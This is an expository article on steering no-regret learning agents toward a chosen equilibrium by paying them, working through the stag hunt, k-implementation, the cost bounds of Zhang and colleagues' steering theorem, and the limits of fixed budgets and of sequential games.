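# Steering Learning Agents by Changing Their Rewards: What a Controller Can Guarantee and What Can Go Wrong

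## Games, learning agents and the outside controller

In game theory and machine learning, steering means changing the rewards of several interacting agents while they learn, so that they settle on a joint behaviour that an outside controller has chosen. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Each adjusts its behaviour in response to its rewards, which depend partly on what the others do. Governments have long used the idea in a loose form. A subsidy for firms that adopt a new technology, or a charge for driving into a city centre, changes what a choice earns or costs but leaves firms and drivers free to choose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues named the problem in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023). Part of the current interest in steering comes from the hope that well-placed rewards could keep groups of AI systems behaving safely.

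### The stag hunt

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, a list of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The stag hunt is a standard example of a game that can go wrong without anyone wishing it to. Two agents each decide whether to hunt or to gather, and a hunt succeeds only if both take part. With the numbers that Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, use, an agent's payoffs are these:

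| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 5 | 0 |
| Agent gathers | 4 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Joint hunting is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switched to gathering would see its payoff drop from 5 to 4. Joint gathering is another because an agent that switched to hunting would see its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Both agents prefer joint hunting, but neither can move the pair there from joint gathering by itself.

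In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random, each hunting with probability 2/3. If an agent's partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns the agent 5p on average and gathering earns 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. These are equal when p is 2/3, so neither agent can do better by changing, and each earns about 3.33. Hunting is better when p is above 2/3 and gathering is better when p is below it, so neither action is dominant, meaning best for an agent whatever the others do. An agent that knew nothing about its partner and guessed that p was 1/2 would gather, because it would expect to earn 3 from gathering and 2.5 from hunting.

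### Why learners drift to gathering

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start and on their learning rule, the procedure by which an agent turns its experience into its next strategy. One much-studied rule is multiplicative weights, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, sets out as follows. After each round the agent observes what each of its actions would have paid against the others' play, and it keeps a running total U(a) for every action a. It gives each action the weight

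(1 + ε)^(U(a)/h)

and in the next round plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight. Here h is the largest possible payoff, and ε, the learning rate, sets how sharply the agent reacts to experience.

In the stag hunt h is 5. Against a partner who hunts with probability p, hunting beats gathering by 3p − 2 on average, so each round multiplies the ratio of the hunting weight to the gathering weight by (1 + ε)^((3p − 2)/5). This ratio shrinks when p is below 2/3. If both agents start below 2/3, each hunts a little less in the next round, which makes hunting less rewarding for the other, and both keep hunting less. The decline starts slowly. With ε = 1 and both agents hunting 60% of the time, the ratio falls by about 3% in the first round; once both hunt only 10% of the time, it falls by about a fifth per round. Two agents that start above 2/3 move toward joint hunting. These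 are average movements, and where agents see only each other's actual choices, chance can move a pair from one side of 2/3 to the other early on. In Hartline's version every action begins with the same weight, so two such agents start by hunting half the time, which is below 2/3, and on average they move toward joint gathering.

That leaves the pairs in which one agent starts above the threshold and the other below. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, solved this case exactly for the same payoffs. They used replicator dynamics, the smooth process that multiplicative weights approaches as its steps become very small. If p and q are the two hunting probabilities, the ratio of p²(1 − p) to q²(1 − q) stays constant along any learning path. The ratio is 1 at the mixed equilibrium, so it is also 1 at every starting point that leads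 there. These points form a curve that separates the pairs that end up hunting from those that end up gathering. If one agent starts by hunting half the time, the other has to start above roughly 81% for both to end up hunting. Of all possible starting pairs, weighted evenly, 73.6% lead to joint gathering and 26.4% to joint hunting.

A payoff of 5 attracts so few learners away from a payoff of 2 because each agent compares only its own two actions, never one joint outcome with another. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) states that games with the same payoff differences between an agent's own actions produce the same replicator paths. Subtracting 4 from an agent's payoff whenever its partner hunts, for example, turns the stag hunt into a game that pays 1 for joint hunting, 2 for joint gathering and 0 for a mismatch, but the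 learning paths do not change. A bonus that an agent receives whichever action it takes therefore has no effect on what it learns, however large the bonus is.

### What no-regret play guarantees

An outsider often does not know which learning rule the agents follow, so much of the theory assumes only a property that many rules share. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best fixed strategy, and a no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the others do. For multiplicative weights with k actions over n rounds, and ε set to √(ln k / n), Hartline bounds expected regret per round by 2h√(ln k / n). In the stag hunt, this bound is 0.83 over a hundred rounds and 0.083 over ten thousand.

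The property requires only weak rationality of an agent, but it excludes some natural rules. An agent that always plays the action with the highest total reward so far can fail it badly, because an opponent who predicts the choice can give that action zero reward every time. Hartline shows that every deterministic rule has this weakness.

If all the agents are no-regret learners, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint outcomes such that no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. If one past round is drawn at random, "no agent regrets its play" and "no agent would gain by a fixed action against this draw" are the same inequality. The result applies only to the average. In Hartline's version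 of rock-paper-scissors, two agents cycle through the same six pairs of actions forever, while their average play converges.

A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Two agents that gather in every round of the stag hunt earn 2 each, less than half of what they could have earned by hunting together. Yet neither has any regret, since always hunting while the other gathered would have earned it 0. Two agents that hunt together in odd rounds and gather together in even ones average 3.5 each, and they have no regret either, since constant gathering would have averaged 3 and constant hunting 2.5. Correlated equilibrium is a stricter standard, which requires that an agent can't gain by switching actions even after learning which one it is about to play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the two notions coincide in games with two agents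 and two actions, so joint gathering meets the stricter standard too.

In larger games the guarantee can be weaker still. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) that a coarse correlated equilibrium may consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, for which some alternative is better whatever the others do. Piliouras and colleagues found the same in congestion games, where agents share roads or machines that slow down with use. They also built no-regret rules under which every agent plays a dominated action in every round. This is possible because regret compares the agent's total with that of one fixed alternative, while the agent switches between actions that are dominated by different alternatives. Piliouras and colleagues chose their rules to produce this outcome, and multiplicative weights would not behave this way, because the weight of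 a strictly dominated action shrinks relative to that of its better alternative in every round. Still, someone who knows only that the agents have no regret cannot rule it out.

### What the controller can do

The controller is the outside party that changes the agents' rewards. Some papers call it the mediator, principal, designer or planner. It starts with an existing interaction among the agents, called the original game, and announces a payment pᵢ(a) for each agent i and each possible outcome a. If the agent's original payoff was uᵢ(a), it now receives uᵢ(a) + pᵢ(a). Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both allow only payments of zero or more, so their controllers can reward agents but cannot fine them. The target is the joint behaviour that the controller wants.

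Offered payments are what the controller promises for every possible outcome, and realised payments are what it hands over for the outcome that occurs. Suppose it offers each agent 2.5 for hunting, whatever the partner does. Hunting now earns 7.5 against 4 beside a hunter, and 2.5 against 2 beside a gatherer, so it becomes dominant, and multiplicative weights leads to joint hunting from any start that gives hunting some weight. But the controller goes on paying a total of 5 per round, even though both agents would by then keep hunting without payment. Zhang and colleagues remark that steering is trivial with unlimited money, so the interesting question is what a controller can do on a budget. Their main theorem is that payments can bring no-regret learners to a target equilibrium while the average realised payment shrinks towards zero.

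The controller cannot forbid an action, give orders or rewrite the agents' learning rules. Its other powers vary with the model. In Zhang and colleagues' basic setting, it knows the original game, watches the agents play, and revises its payments from round to round. It knows nothing about the learning rules except an upper limit on regret, which is calculated from payoffs that include the payments. In some of their results, it also gives advice, meaning private recommendations to agents before they act.

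In Huang and colleagues' setting, the controller cannot send the agents advice, has a fixed number of rounds, and cannot reset the agents for a second attempt. It knows the game and has a finite list of candidate learning rules, including the one the agents actually use. Huang and colleagues measure success by the steering gap, which is how far the agents' final strategies fall short of the goal, and the steering cost, which is the total paid over all rounds. Zhang and colleagues instead study average play as the number of rounds grows without limit, so a guarantee of one kind does not carry over to the other.

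### Three neighbouring methods

Mechanism design also arranges incentives so that self-interested agents produce a desired result, but the designer writes the game from scratch, as an auctioneer does when deciding how bids turn into prices. In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, Najib and Perelli (2024) use the term equilibrium design for the case where the designer may only modify incentives in an existing game, as a city does when it puts a price on roads people already use. They judge a change by either the best or the worst equilibrium it leaves. The choice matters in the stag hunt, where the best equilibrium needs no improvement but each agent loses 3 in the worst. Steering is equilibrium design with learning agents, so the path to the equilibrium and the total payments along it also matter.

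Engineers often add rewards simply to speed up learning when the real reward is rare, and they usually want the solution to stay the same. The classic method, potential-based shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any scoring of situations and γ is the discount the agent applies to later rewards. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the ranking of strategies does not change, and in games with several agents neither does the set of Nash equilibria. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, pursue the same aim with extra rewards that the system learns by itself, and they treat any change to the equilibria as a risk to avoid. A controller that steers agents may want to change the equilibria. The distinction between shaping and steering is not entirely sharp, because shaping that preserves the set of equilibria can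 still change which of them the learners reach, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

The third method is to give all agents one shared reward, such as the sum of their payoffs. This is sometimes enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Garrido-Merchán shows that summing their rewards makes cooperation the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the sum is 10 for joint hunting and 4 for everything else. Joint gathering remains an equilibrium only because an agent who switches to hunting alone gets the same reward, and learners who give hunting any weight will move towards it.

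But a shared reward assumes that the controller can set everything the agents receive. A controller limited to payments could imitate it only by paying each agent whatever the other earned, which costs 10 per round indefinitely when the agents hunt together. A shared reward also doesn't solve coordination in general. Two agents trying to meet at either of two equally good places already want the same thing, but they can still choose different places. In a large team, each agent also has to work out how much it contributed to the shared total.

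### The safety claim as a chain of premises

To use steering as a safety measure, a controller would choose a safe joint behaviour and adjust the agents' rewards so that they learn that behaviour and keep to it. This works only if seven conditions all hold. The theorems mostly concern the first three and assume the rest, although Huang and colleagues partly relax the fifth.

1. Payments can make the target an equilibrium. Joint hunting is one already. "One hunts, the other gathers" is not, and would hold only while the controller kept paying both agents.
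2. The learners reach the target, and not some other equilibrium of the changed game.
3. The controller can bear the cost, which includes being able to honour offers it hopes never to pay.
4. The controller knows the agents' payoffs. If gathering beside a hunter is really worth 6 and not 4, joint hunting is no equilibrium at all.
5. The controller knows the agents' learning rule, or at least enough about it to predict how they will respond.
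6. The target is good. Joint hunting is good for the two hunters, but the same payoffs could describe two sellers who both keep their prices high.
7. The agents respond to reward. Multiplicative weights does so by construction, whereas for an agent built on a language model it is something to find out by experiment.

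## Payments that make the target every agent's best choice

A target can be one equilibrium among several, the only equilibrium, or the outcome when every agent plays a dominant action. Without payments, joint hunting is one of several equilibria in the stag hunt, but almost three quarters of starting pairs lead to gathering.

The controller can make joint hunting the only equilibrium by changing the rewards of just one agent. If it offers only the first agent 2.5 for hunting beside a gatherer, that agent earns 5 from hunting beside a hunter and 2.5 beside a gatherer. Gathering would earn it 4 and 2, so it hunts in either case. The second agent's best reply is then to hunt too. Hunting is still not dominant for the second agent, because it would do better to gather beside a gatherer. If the controller makes the same offer to both agents, hunting becomes dominant for both.

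If a controller leaves several equilibria in place, whether the agents reach the target depends on where they start. Leaving a single Nash equilibrium can also fail, because the average play of no-regret learners is only guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and a game with one Nash equilibrium can have many of those. The controller can avoid both problems by making each agent's target action strictly dominant. If that action beats every alternative by some margin whatever the other agents do, an agent accumulates regret whenever it plays anything else, so the target is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

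### One good equilibrium or only good ones

Research on equilibrium design distinguishes weak from strong implementation. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) define weak implementation to mean that the controller's goal holds in at least one Nash equilibrium of the game with rewards. Strong implementation requires that an equilibrium exists and that the goal holds in all of them.

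Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which two robots carry parcels between opposite corners of a grid of six squares. Each move reduces a robot's reward by 1 and each delivery adds 3. The shortest trip takes two moves and can go through either of two middle squares, so a robot averages 1/2 per move on both routes. In some equilibria the robots use different middle squares, but in others they enter the same one on every trip and may collide. A controller that wants to prevent repeated collisions has a weak implementation without making any payments, because a safe equilibrium already exists. For a strong implementation, the controller pays one robot an extra 1 for each trip through one of the middle squares and pays the other robot the same amount for using the other square. Each robot then averages 1 per move on its own route and less on any other, so every remaining equilibrium keeps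 them apart.

In an example from Najib and Perelli, the controller has a payoff of its own. A robot can carry goods through a left-hand corridor to a delivery point, or it can move back and forth without delivering anything. The robot gains nothing either way, so every path is an equilibrium. The controller gains 1 when the robot uses the left corridor and 2 when it delivers, so it averages 1 per step on the three-step delivery cycle and 0 in the worst equilibrium. A reward of 1 for each delivery through the left corridor removes the equilibria in which the robot delivers nothing, and the controller's worst case rises to 2/3 per step after the reward is deducted. If the controller rewards only every second delivery, the worst case rises to 5/6. With one reward per k deliveries it is 1 − 1/(3k), which approaches 1 as k grows. This calculation assumes that the robot already plays an equilibrium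 of the endless game, so it doesn't show how long a learner would take to discover a reward that comes once in a thousand deliveries.

Strong implementation can also be harder to compute. For a restricted class of goals, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that weak implementation is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no fast general way to find one is known. Strong implementation is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems, because a solver must find rewards and then rule out every bad equilibrium they leave. For goals in full linear temporal logic, a language for describing how a system behaves over time, the two problems are equally hard.

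### Promises that never fall due

Making the target a dominant choice costs nothing for many targets, even though it sounds more expensive than either kind of equilibrium design. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first presented in 2003) studies how little an outsider can pay to bring about a chosen outcome when its only power is that the agents believe its promises of payment. The paper assumes only that the agents avoid dominated actions. A k-implementation is a set of promises that leads such agents to the desired outcome and costs the outsider at most k when they reach it.

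Their opening example has two agents who each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If they share a provider, each earns half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants the agents to split up, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. If the second agent chooses the fast provider, the first now earns 13 by choosing fast and 4 by choosing slow. If the second chooses the slow provider, the first earns 6 by choosing fast and 2 by choosing slow. The fast provider is therefore dominant for the first agent, and the slow provider is similarly dominant for the second. The agents split up, and the outsider pays nothing.

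Monderer and Tennenholtz give an exact price for any single target z:

k(z) = Σᵢ [ maxₓ uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z) ]

Here uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) is what agent i earns from action x while all the others play their actions in z. Each bracket is the most that one agent could gain by deviating from the target on its own. The outsider has to pay each agent this amount at the target, or that agent would deviate. Promises for all other outcomes can be as large as needed, because the agents never reach those outcomes. Every bracket is zero exactly when no agent can gain by deviating on its own, so a target has a zero-cost implementation if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. The formula covers one outcome at a time. Finding the cheapest promises for a whole set of acceptable outcomes, such as "no collision", is NP-hard.

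In the stag hunt, the promise insures each agent against hunting while its partner gathers. Dividing all payoffs by 5, so that they lie between 0 and 1, gives an agent 1 when both hunt, 0 when it hunts and its partner gathers, 0.8 when it gathers and its partner hunts, and 0.4 when both gather. The controller promises 1 to any agent that hunts while its partner gathers. Hunting then earns 1 whatever the partner does, while gathering earns at most 0.8. When both hunt, the controller pays nothing.

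The same promise works for any pure Nash equilibrium, in which each agent plays one definite action, as long as payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the others play their parts, the agent does best to play its own, by the definition of an equilibrium. If someone else deviates, playing its part gives the agent at least the promised 1, and no alternative gives more than 1. The agent's part is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that no alternative is ever better.

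### A small bonus to break ties

Weak dominance is enough for agents that rule out dominated actions, but not for no-regret learners. If gathering beside a hunter in the stag hunt earns 1 instead of 0.8, joint hunting is still a Nash equilibrium and the insurance still makes hunting weakly dominant. But suppose one agent always gathers and the other always hunts. The gatherer earns 1, the same as it would have earned by hunting. The hunter earns 0 from the game and 1 from the controller, and would have earned 0.4 by gathering. Neither has any regret, yet they never reach the target and the controller pays out 1 in every round.

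Zhang and colleagues close this gap with a small bonus α for playing one's part. Under their scheme, an agent that doesn't play its part receives nothing. An agent that does receives α if all the others play theirs, and 1 + α if at least one of them does not. In the scaled stag hunt this gives:

| Agent | Partner | Original payoff | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts | Hunts | 1 | α | 1 + α |
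| Hunts | Gathers | 0 | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Gathers | Hunts | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gathers | Gathers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Suppose the agents randomise, and agent j plays its part of the target with probability xⱼ. Agent i's expected payment is then xᵢ(1 + α − Πxⱼ), where the product runs over all the other agents.

Let R(T) be the controller's upper limit on each agent's regret over T rounds, where R(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. A payment scheme solves the steering problem if the average realised payment to every agent and the distance between average play and the target also shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues measure this distance by summing, over all possible outcomes, the absolute difference between how often each outcome occurred and how often it would occur under the target. For a pure target, the distance is twice the share of rounds that ended in any other outcome.

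Their theorem covers games in which all the agents act once and at the same time; sequential games need a different scheme. With n agents, let ε = 4nR(T)/T and α = √ε, and let T be large enough that α is at most 1. Then the average payment to each agent and the distance from the target are both at most 2√ε.

### The proof

First, each agent earns at least α more by playing its part in the target than by doing anything else, whatever the others do. If all the others play their parts, the agent's own part is at least as good as any alternative in the original game, and the bonus for playing it adds α. If another agent deviates, an agent that plays its part earns at least 0 from the game and 1 + α from the controller, while an agent that doesn't earns at most 1.

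This margin turns a limit on regret into a limit on deviation. Let dᵢ be the average probability, over all T rounds, with which agent i plays something other than its part. By playing its part throughout, the agent would have earned at least αdᵢ more per round, so its regret per round is at least αdᵢ. Zhang and colleagues state the limit R(T) for payoffs rescaled to a range of 1. With payments included, the range can be as wide as 2 + α, which is at most 3, so the agent's unscaled regret is at most 3R(T), and the 4 in the theorem covers this. Therefore αdᵢ ≤ 4R(T)/T. Adding up over the n agents and dividing by α gives

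d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ ε/α = √ε.

A round misses the target only if at least one agent deviates, so the share of missed rounds is at most √ε on average. The distance is twice this share, which gives the bound of 2√ε.

The same inequality also bounds the payments. An agent collects at most α in every round, plus 1 in the rounds when some other agent deviates, so its average payment is at most α + ε/α. A larger α raises the bonus in every round but allows fewer deviations for which the controller has to compensate the other agents. The bound is smallest at α = √ε, where it equals 2√ε.

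Nothing in the argument depends on where the agents start or which no-regret rule they use.

### How fast the cost falls

The guarantee becomes strong only after many rounds. For two agents with R(T) = √T, the right order of magnitude for multiplicative weights with two actions, ε is 8/√T. At a million rounds √ε is about 0.089, so the agents may still miss the target in 9% of rounds, and the bound on the average payment to each agent is about 0.18, in a game whose best outcome pays 1. The payment bound falls to about 0.057 at a hundred million rounds and to 0.01 at about a hundred billion.

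Total spending keeps rising. The bound on average spending per round falls with the fourth root of T, so the bound on the total grows as T to the power 3/4. Between a million and a hundred million rounds, it grows about 32-fold, from roughly 180,000 per agent to 5.7 million. Steering "at vanishing cost" means that the average cost per round approaches zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a controller with a fixed budget can cover the total.

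These figures are for the worst case, in which an agent is indifferent between the target and some alternative until the bonus breaks the tie. The stag hunt is much easier. Even without the bonus, the insurance makes hunting better than gathering by 0.2 when the partner hunts and by 0.6 when the partner gathers. An agent's regret per round is therefore at least 0.2dᵢ. It is also at most 2/√T, a limit that is not rescaled when payments are at most 1. So dᵢ and the average payment to the partner are both at most 10/√T.

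| Rounds | General bound: average payment per agent | General bound: total per agent | Stag hunt, no bonus: average payment per agent | Stag hunt, no bonus: total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 | 180,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 0.057 | 5.7 million | 0.001 | 100,000 |

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, proved the same pattern for a controller that can raise or lower payoffs. If the target actions are better by a fixed margin, the number of rounds off target and the controller's total cost both grow no faster than the agents' regret, which is about √T for standard rules. Each agent observes only its own losses, not the others' actions. The faster rate depends on the controller being right that the margin exists. In the variant where gathering beside a hunter earns 1, a controller that left out the bonus could pay 1 per round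 for as long as the game lasted.

### Offered and realised payments

Monderer and Tennenholtz's agents reason from the announced promises, so they play the target actions immediately and the outsider pays nothing. Learners start elsewhere and have to reach the target through repeated play. Along the way, the controller compensates those that play their target actions while others do not. The realised cost is therefore exactly zero in k-implementation, but in steering the cost per round only shrinks towards zero.

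*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reports this transition in simulation. The controller starts without knowing the agents' payoffs, sends them advice, and pays a small bonus for obeying plus a larger compensation to an agent that obeys while another does not. In results averaged over 20 runs of a stag hunt with payoffs of 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.6, the agents followed the advice after the first few updates. From then on, the controller paid each agent only the bonus, which also declined. Joint hunting took longer to emerge because the controller was still learning what to recommend.

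The controller can end up paying far less than it offers. Yorulmaz and Başar's theorem covers a version of the scheme that also handles sequential games. With two agents, a million rounds and no payoff above 1, the controller in that version sets the bonus at about 0.18 and the compensation at about 90. In Zhang and colleagues' simpler scheme, the controller never owes an agent more than 1 + α per round, but it can owe many agents that much in the same round. If one agent out of a hundred deviates, the other 99 each receive 1 + α. A single faulty agent that never learned would therefore cost the controller more than 99 in every round, even though the other agents were behaving exactly as it wished. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every agent has vanishing regret.

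The cost of a scheme therefore depends on whether it includes all promised rewards or only those paid. Gutierrez and colleagues charge their controller for every reward it promises, summed over agents and situations, even if no agent collects it. Najib and Perelli deduct only what the controller pays and separately cap what it may pay in one step. The stag hunt insurance costs 2 by the first method, one unit for each agent, but nothing by the second once both agents hunt. Both figures matter for making credible promises, since agents that doubt the controller's ability to pay have less reason to trust the insurance.

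### Targets that are not equilibria

If the target is not an equilibrium of the original game, the controller has to keep paying in every round. In the scaled stag hunt, suppose the target is for the first agent to hunt and the second to gather. The hunter earns 0 but could earn 0.4 by gathering, and the gatherer earns 0.8 but could earn 1 by hunting. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives a payment of 0.6 per round, or 600,000 over a million rounds.

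The controller can't phase out these payments and keep the learners at the target. Suppose the learners play the target in nearly all rounds while the hunter's average payment stays below 0.4, say at 0.3. By always gathering, the hunter would have earned about 0.4 per round from the game, and possibly more if the controller also paid for gathering, since payments are never negative. Its regret would settle at 0.1 per round or more, which contradicts the assumption that it is a no-regret learner. The controller can lower the payment for a while, but the agent will then begin to move away from the target.

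Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, reached the same conclusion for a game in which two agents decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The controller knows the conditions and can send public signals about them. Payments whose total grows more slowly than the number of rounds are enough when the target is a pure Nash equilibrium of a game without this uncertainty. Such payments can fail if the controller picks the target freely, even when combined with signals, and Yorulmaz and colleagues derive a minimum payment per round for that case.

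A permanent payment may still be worth making. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the controller its own payoff and have it maximise that payoff minus its payments. They define a correlated equilibrium with payments as a plan of advice and payments under which no agent gains by disobeying. Against some no-regret agents, no controller can do better than the best such plan, apart from an error that vanishes over time. A controller can approach the value of that plan over many rounds, even if it doesn't know the agents' payoffs at first. In the stag hunt, a controller choosing between the mismatched pair and joint hunting should pay for the mismatch only if it values the mismatch at least 0.6 more per round.

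All this assumes that the controller can only add to payoffs. If it can also impose fines, it can hold the mismatched pair without paying anything. Fining the first agent 0.5 whenever it gathers and the second agent 0.3 whenever it hunts makes their target actions strictly dominant, and neither agent is fined while both comply. The first agent then earns 0 in every round and has no better option. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the controller can hold almost any target at a vanishing average cost, and they point out that attackers can use it as well as benevolent designers. A controller limited to payments has to compensate agents for whatever they give up, so targets that go against the agents' interests are expensive.

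## Sequential games, advice and the limits of steering

Even if the average payment vanishes, the total can grow without limit. Many controllers would rather set aside a fixed sum, use it to move the agents to a good equilibrium, and then leave them there. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed sum is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners, even when the controller knows all the agents' payoffs. Their other results on what a controller can and cannot reach also assume that it knows these payoffs.

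### Why no fixed budget is enough

The proof uses two agents that choose between actions A and B. Each earns 1 if both choose B, 0.5 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. The controller wants both to choose B and can spend at most M in total, however long the game lasts. For the first M² rounds, the agents play any Nash equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. After that, they both play A whenever that is an equilibrium. The controller can only prevent that equilibrium by offering an agent more than 0.5 to play B while the other plays A, since the agent gives up 0.5 by switching. The agents then play that combination, which costs the controller more than 0.5 each time, so it can afford fewer than 2M such rounds.

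These agents count as no-regret learners. They incur no regret in rounds where they play an equilibrium and, after rescaling, at most one unit in each mismatched round. The mismatches begin only after round M², when 2√T is larger than 2M, so total regret never exceeds 2√T. Yet the agents never play the target after the first M² rounds. With a budget of 100, they play it in at most the first 10,000 rounds. The same argument applies to the scaled stag hunt, where the controller has to offer more than 0.4 to make an agent hunt beside a gatherer.

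The agents in this proof follow a contrived rule, and steering more ordinary learners may require much smaller payments. Suppose two agents use multiplicative weights with ε = 1 in the unscaled stag hunt, start by hunting half the time, and learn from each other's hunting probabilities. The controller offers each of them 2.5 for hunting, which raises the largest possible payoff h to 7.5. After four rounds, each agent hunts about 69% of the time, and the controller has paid an expected total of about 11.4. Since both agents are now above the threshold of 2/3, they go on to hunt together without further payments. A controller that knows the learning rule can rely on this, but knowing only a limit on regret is not enough.

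### Games with several moves

Poker, bargaining and many other interactions unfold over several moves. An extensive-form game represents such an interaction as a tree. Each branching point is a decision by an agent or a chance event, and each path through the tree leads to an ending that determines everyone's payoffs. An agent may be unable to tell some of its decision points apart, as when a poker player can't see an opponent's cards, so it must behave the same way at all of those points. A strategy is a plan for every decision the agent might face, including decisions that never come up. An agent complies if it follows its part of the target plan.

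In a simultaneous game, the controller could pay a fixed sum to any agent that played its part while someone else did not. The equivalent rule for whole plans is not linear in the agent's strategy, and without that property it becomes unclear what minimising regret in a tree even means. For a controller that sees every agent's full plan after each round, Zhang and colleagues therefore build the payment from three terms:

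pᵢ = α·m(xᵢ) + [uᵢ(xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] − minₓ′ [uᵢ(x′, d₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x′, x₋ᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the agent's strategy, x₋ᵢ is the others' strategies, d₋ᵢ is the others' parts of the target, and m(xᵢ) measures how closely the agent follows its own part.

The first term is the small bonus for complying. The second is compensation equal to what the agent would have earned if all the others had complied, minus what it actually earned. Adding this compensation to the original payoff gives the agent the reward it would have had among compliant partners, so their mistakes no longer affect its choices.

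Compensation alone could be negative, because an agent sometimes benefits when others deviate, but this controller cannot impose fines. The third term therefore subtracts the lowest compensation that any of the agent's strategies could have produced, so the result is never below zero. This correction depends only on what the others do, so it is the same whichever strategy the agent chooses and has no effect on learning.

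In the scaled stag hunt, with joint hunting as the target, the terms work out as follows:

| Agent | Partner | Original payoff | Bonus | Compensation | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts | Hunts | 1 | α | 0 | 0 | 1 + α |
| Gathers | Hunts | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hunts | Gathers | 0 | α | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 + α |
| Gathers | Gathers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Hunting is now better by 0.2 + α whatever the partner does. The correction also saves money here, because a hunter whose partner gathers receives 0.6 + α instead of the 1 + α that the simpler insurance would pay.

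The rest of the proof follows the simultaneous case, because complying again beats every alternative by at least α. No single payment exceeds 3, and if regret grows like √T, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink like T^(−1/4). But the constants are much worse. The bound is proportional to the number of endings in the tree, and the theorem applies only once α is smaller than one divided by that number. For two agents in a game with 1,000 endings, α takes 64 trillion rounds to become that small. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants and expect that better ones exist.

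### When the controller sees only the moves

A controller watching a hand of poker sees the bets the players made, but not what they would have done with other cards. If it observes only the moves, it can base payments only on which ending the game reached. It then can't use the compensation scheme, which depends on what players would have done at points the game never reached. This limit doesn't arise in simultaneous games, where there is nothing to observe beyond the moves.

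Zhang and colleagues show that in this setting no constant cap on individual payments works for every game. Their counterexample is a stag hunt with n agents and n + 1 equally likely situations. In each of the first n situations, a different agent acts alone and earns 0.5 for gathering or nothing for hunting. In the last, the agents move in turn, starting with one chosen at random. Everyone earns 1 if all hunt, but as soon as one gathers, the game ends and everyone gets nothing. An agent can't tell which situation it is in, so it makes a single choice between hunting and gathering.

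If everyone hunts, each agent earns 1/(n + 1) on average and would earn half as much by gathering, so universal hunting is an equilibrium. Universal gathering is another, because an agent that hunts by itself gets nothing. To move one agent away from universal gathering, the controller has to make up the 0.5/(n + 1) that the agent would lose, which it can do at only two endings.

In one of these endings, the agent acts alone and hunts. A payment slightly above 0.5 would be enough there, but this ending is just as common once everyone hunts, so the controller would have to keep paying. In the other ending, the agent moves first in the group hunt and hunts, and the next agent gathers. This never happens at the target, so an offer there costs nothing in the long run. But while the others gather, the agent reaches this ending with probability only 1/(n(n + 1)), and the payment would have to exceed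 n/2. A cap of 8 rules out such a payment for 16 or more agents.

The full proof also covers mixtures of the two payments and takes n to be at least four times the cap. In each round, the agents gather if that is still an equilibrium under the payments, and otherwise play another equilibrium. Their regret is never above zero. Yet the loss of total welfare plus the payments is at least 1/(4(n + 1)) in every round, so the loss and the payments cannot both vanish.

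The controller can get around this if the cap may grow with the number of rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each agent receives a small bonus α if everyone has complied by the end of a round. Otherwise, every agent that has complied receives a large payment P, and the others receive nothing. The controller fixes both amounts in advance from the planned number of rounds T, with α shrinking like T^(−1/8) and P growing like T^(1/8). In the many-agent stag hunt, P exceeds n/2 once T is large enough, while an agent that hunts alone collects only α. The scheme can be very expensive early on, because an agent that had no move to make counts as having complied. When one agent gathers alone, all the bystanders receive P.

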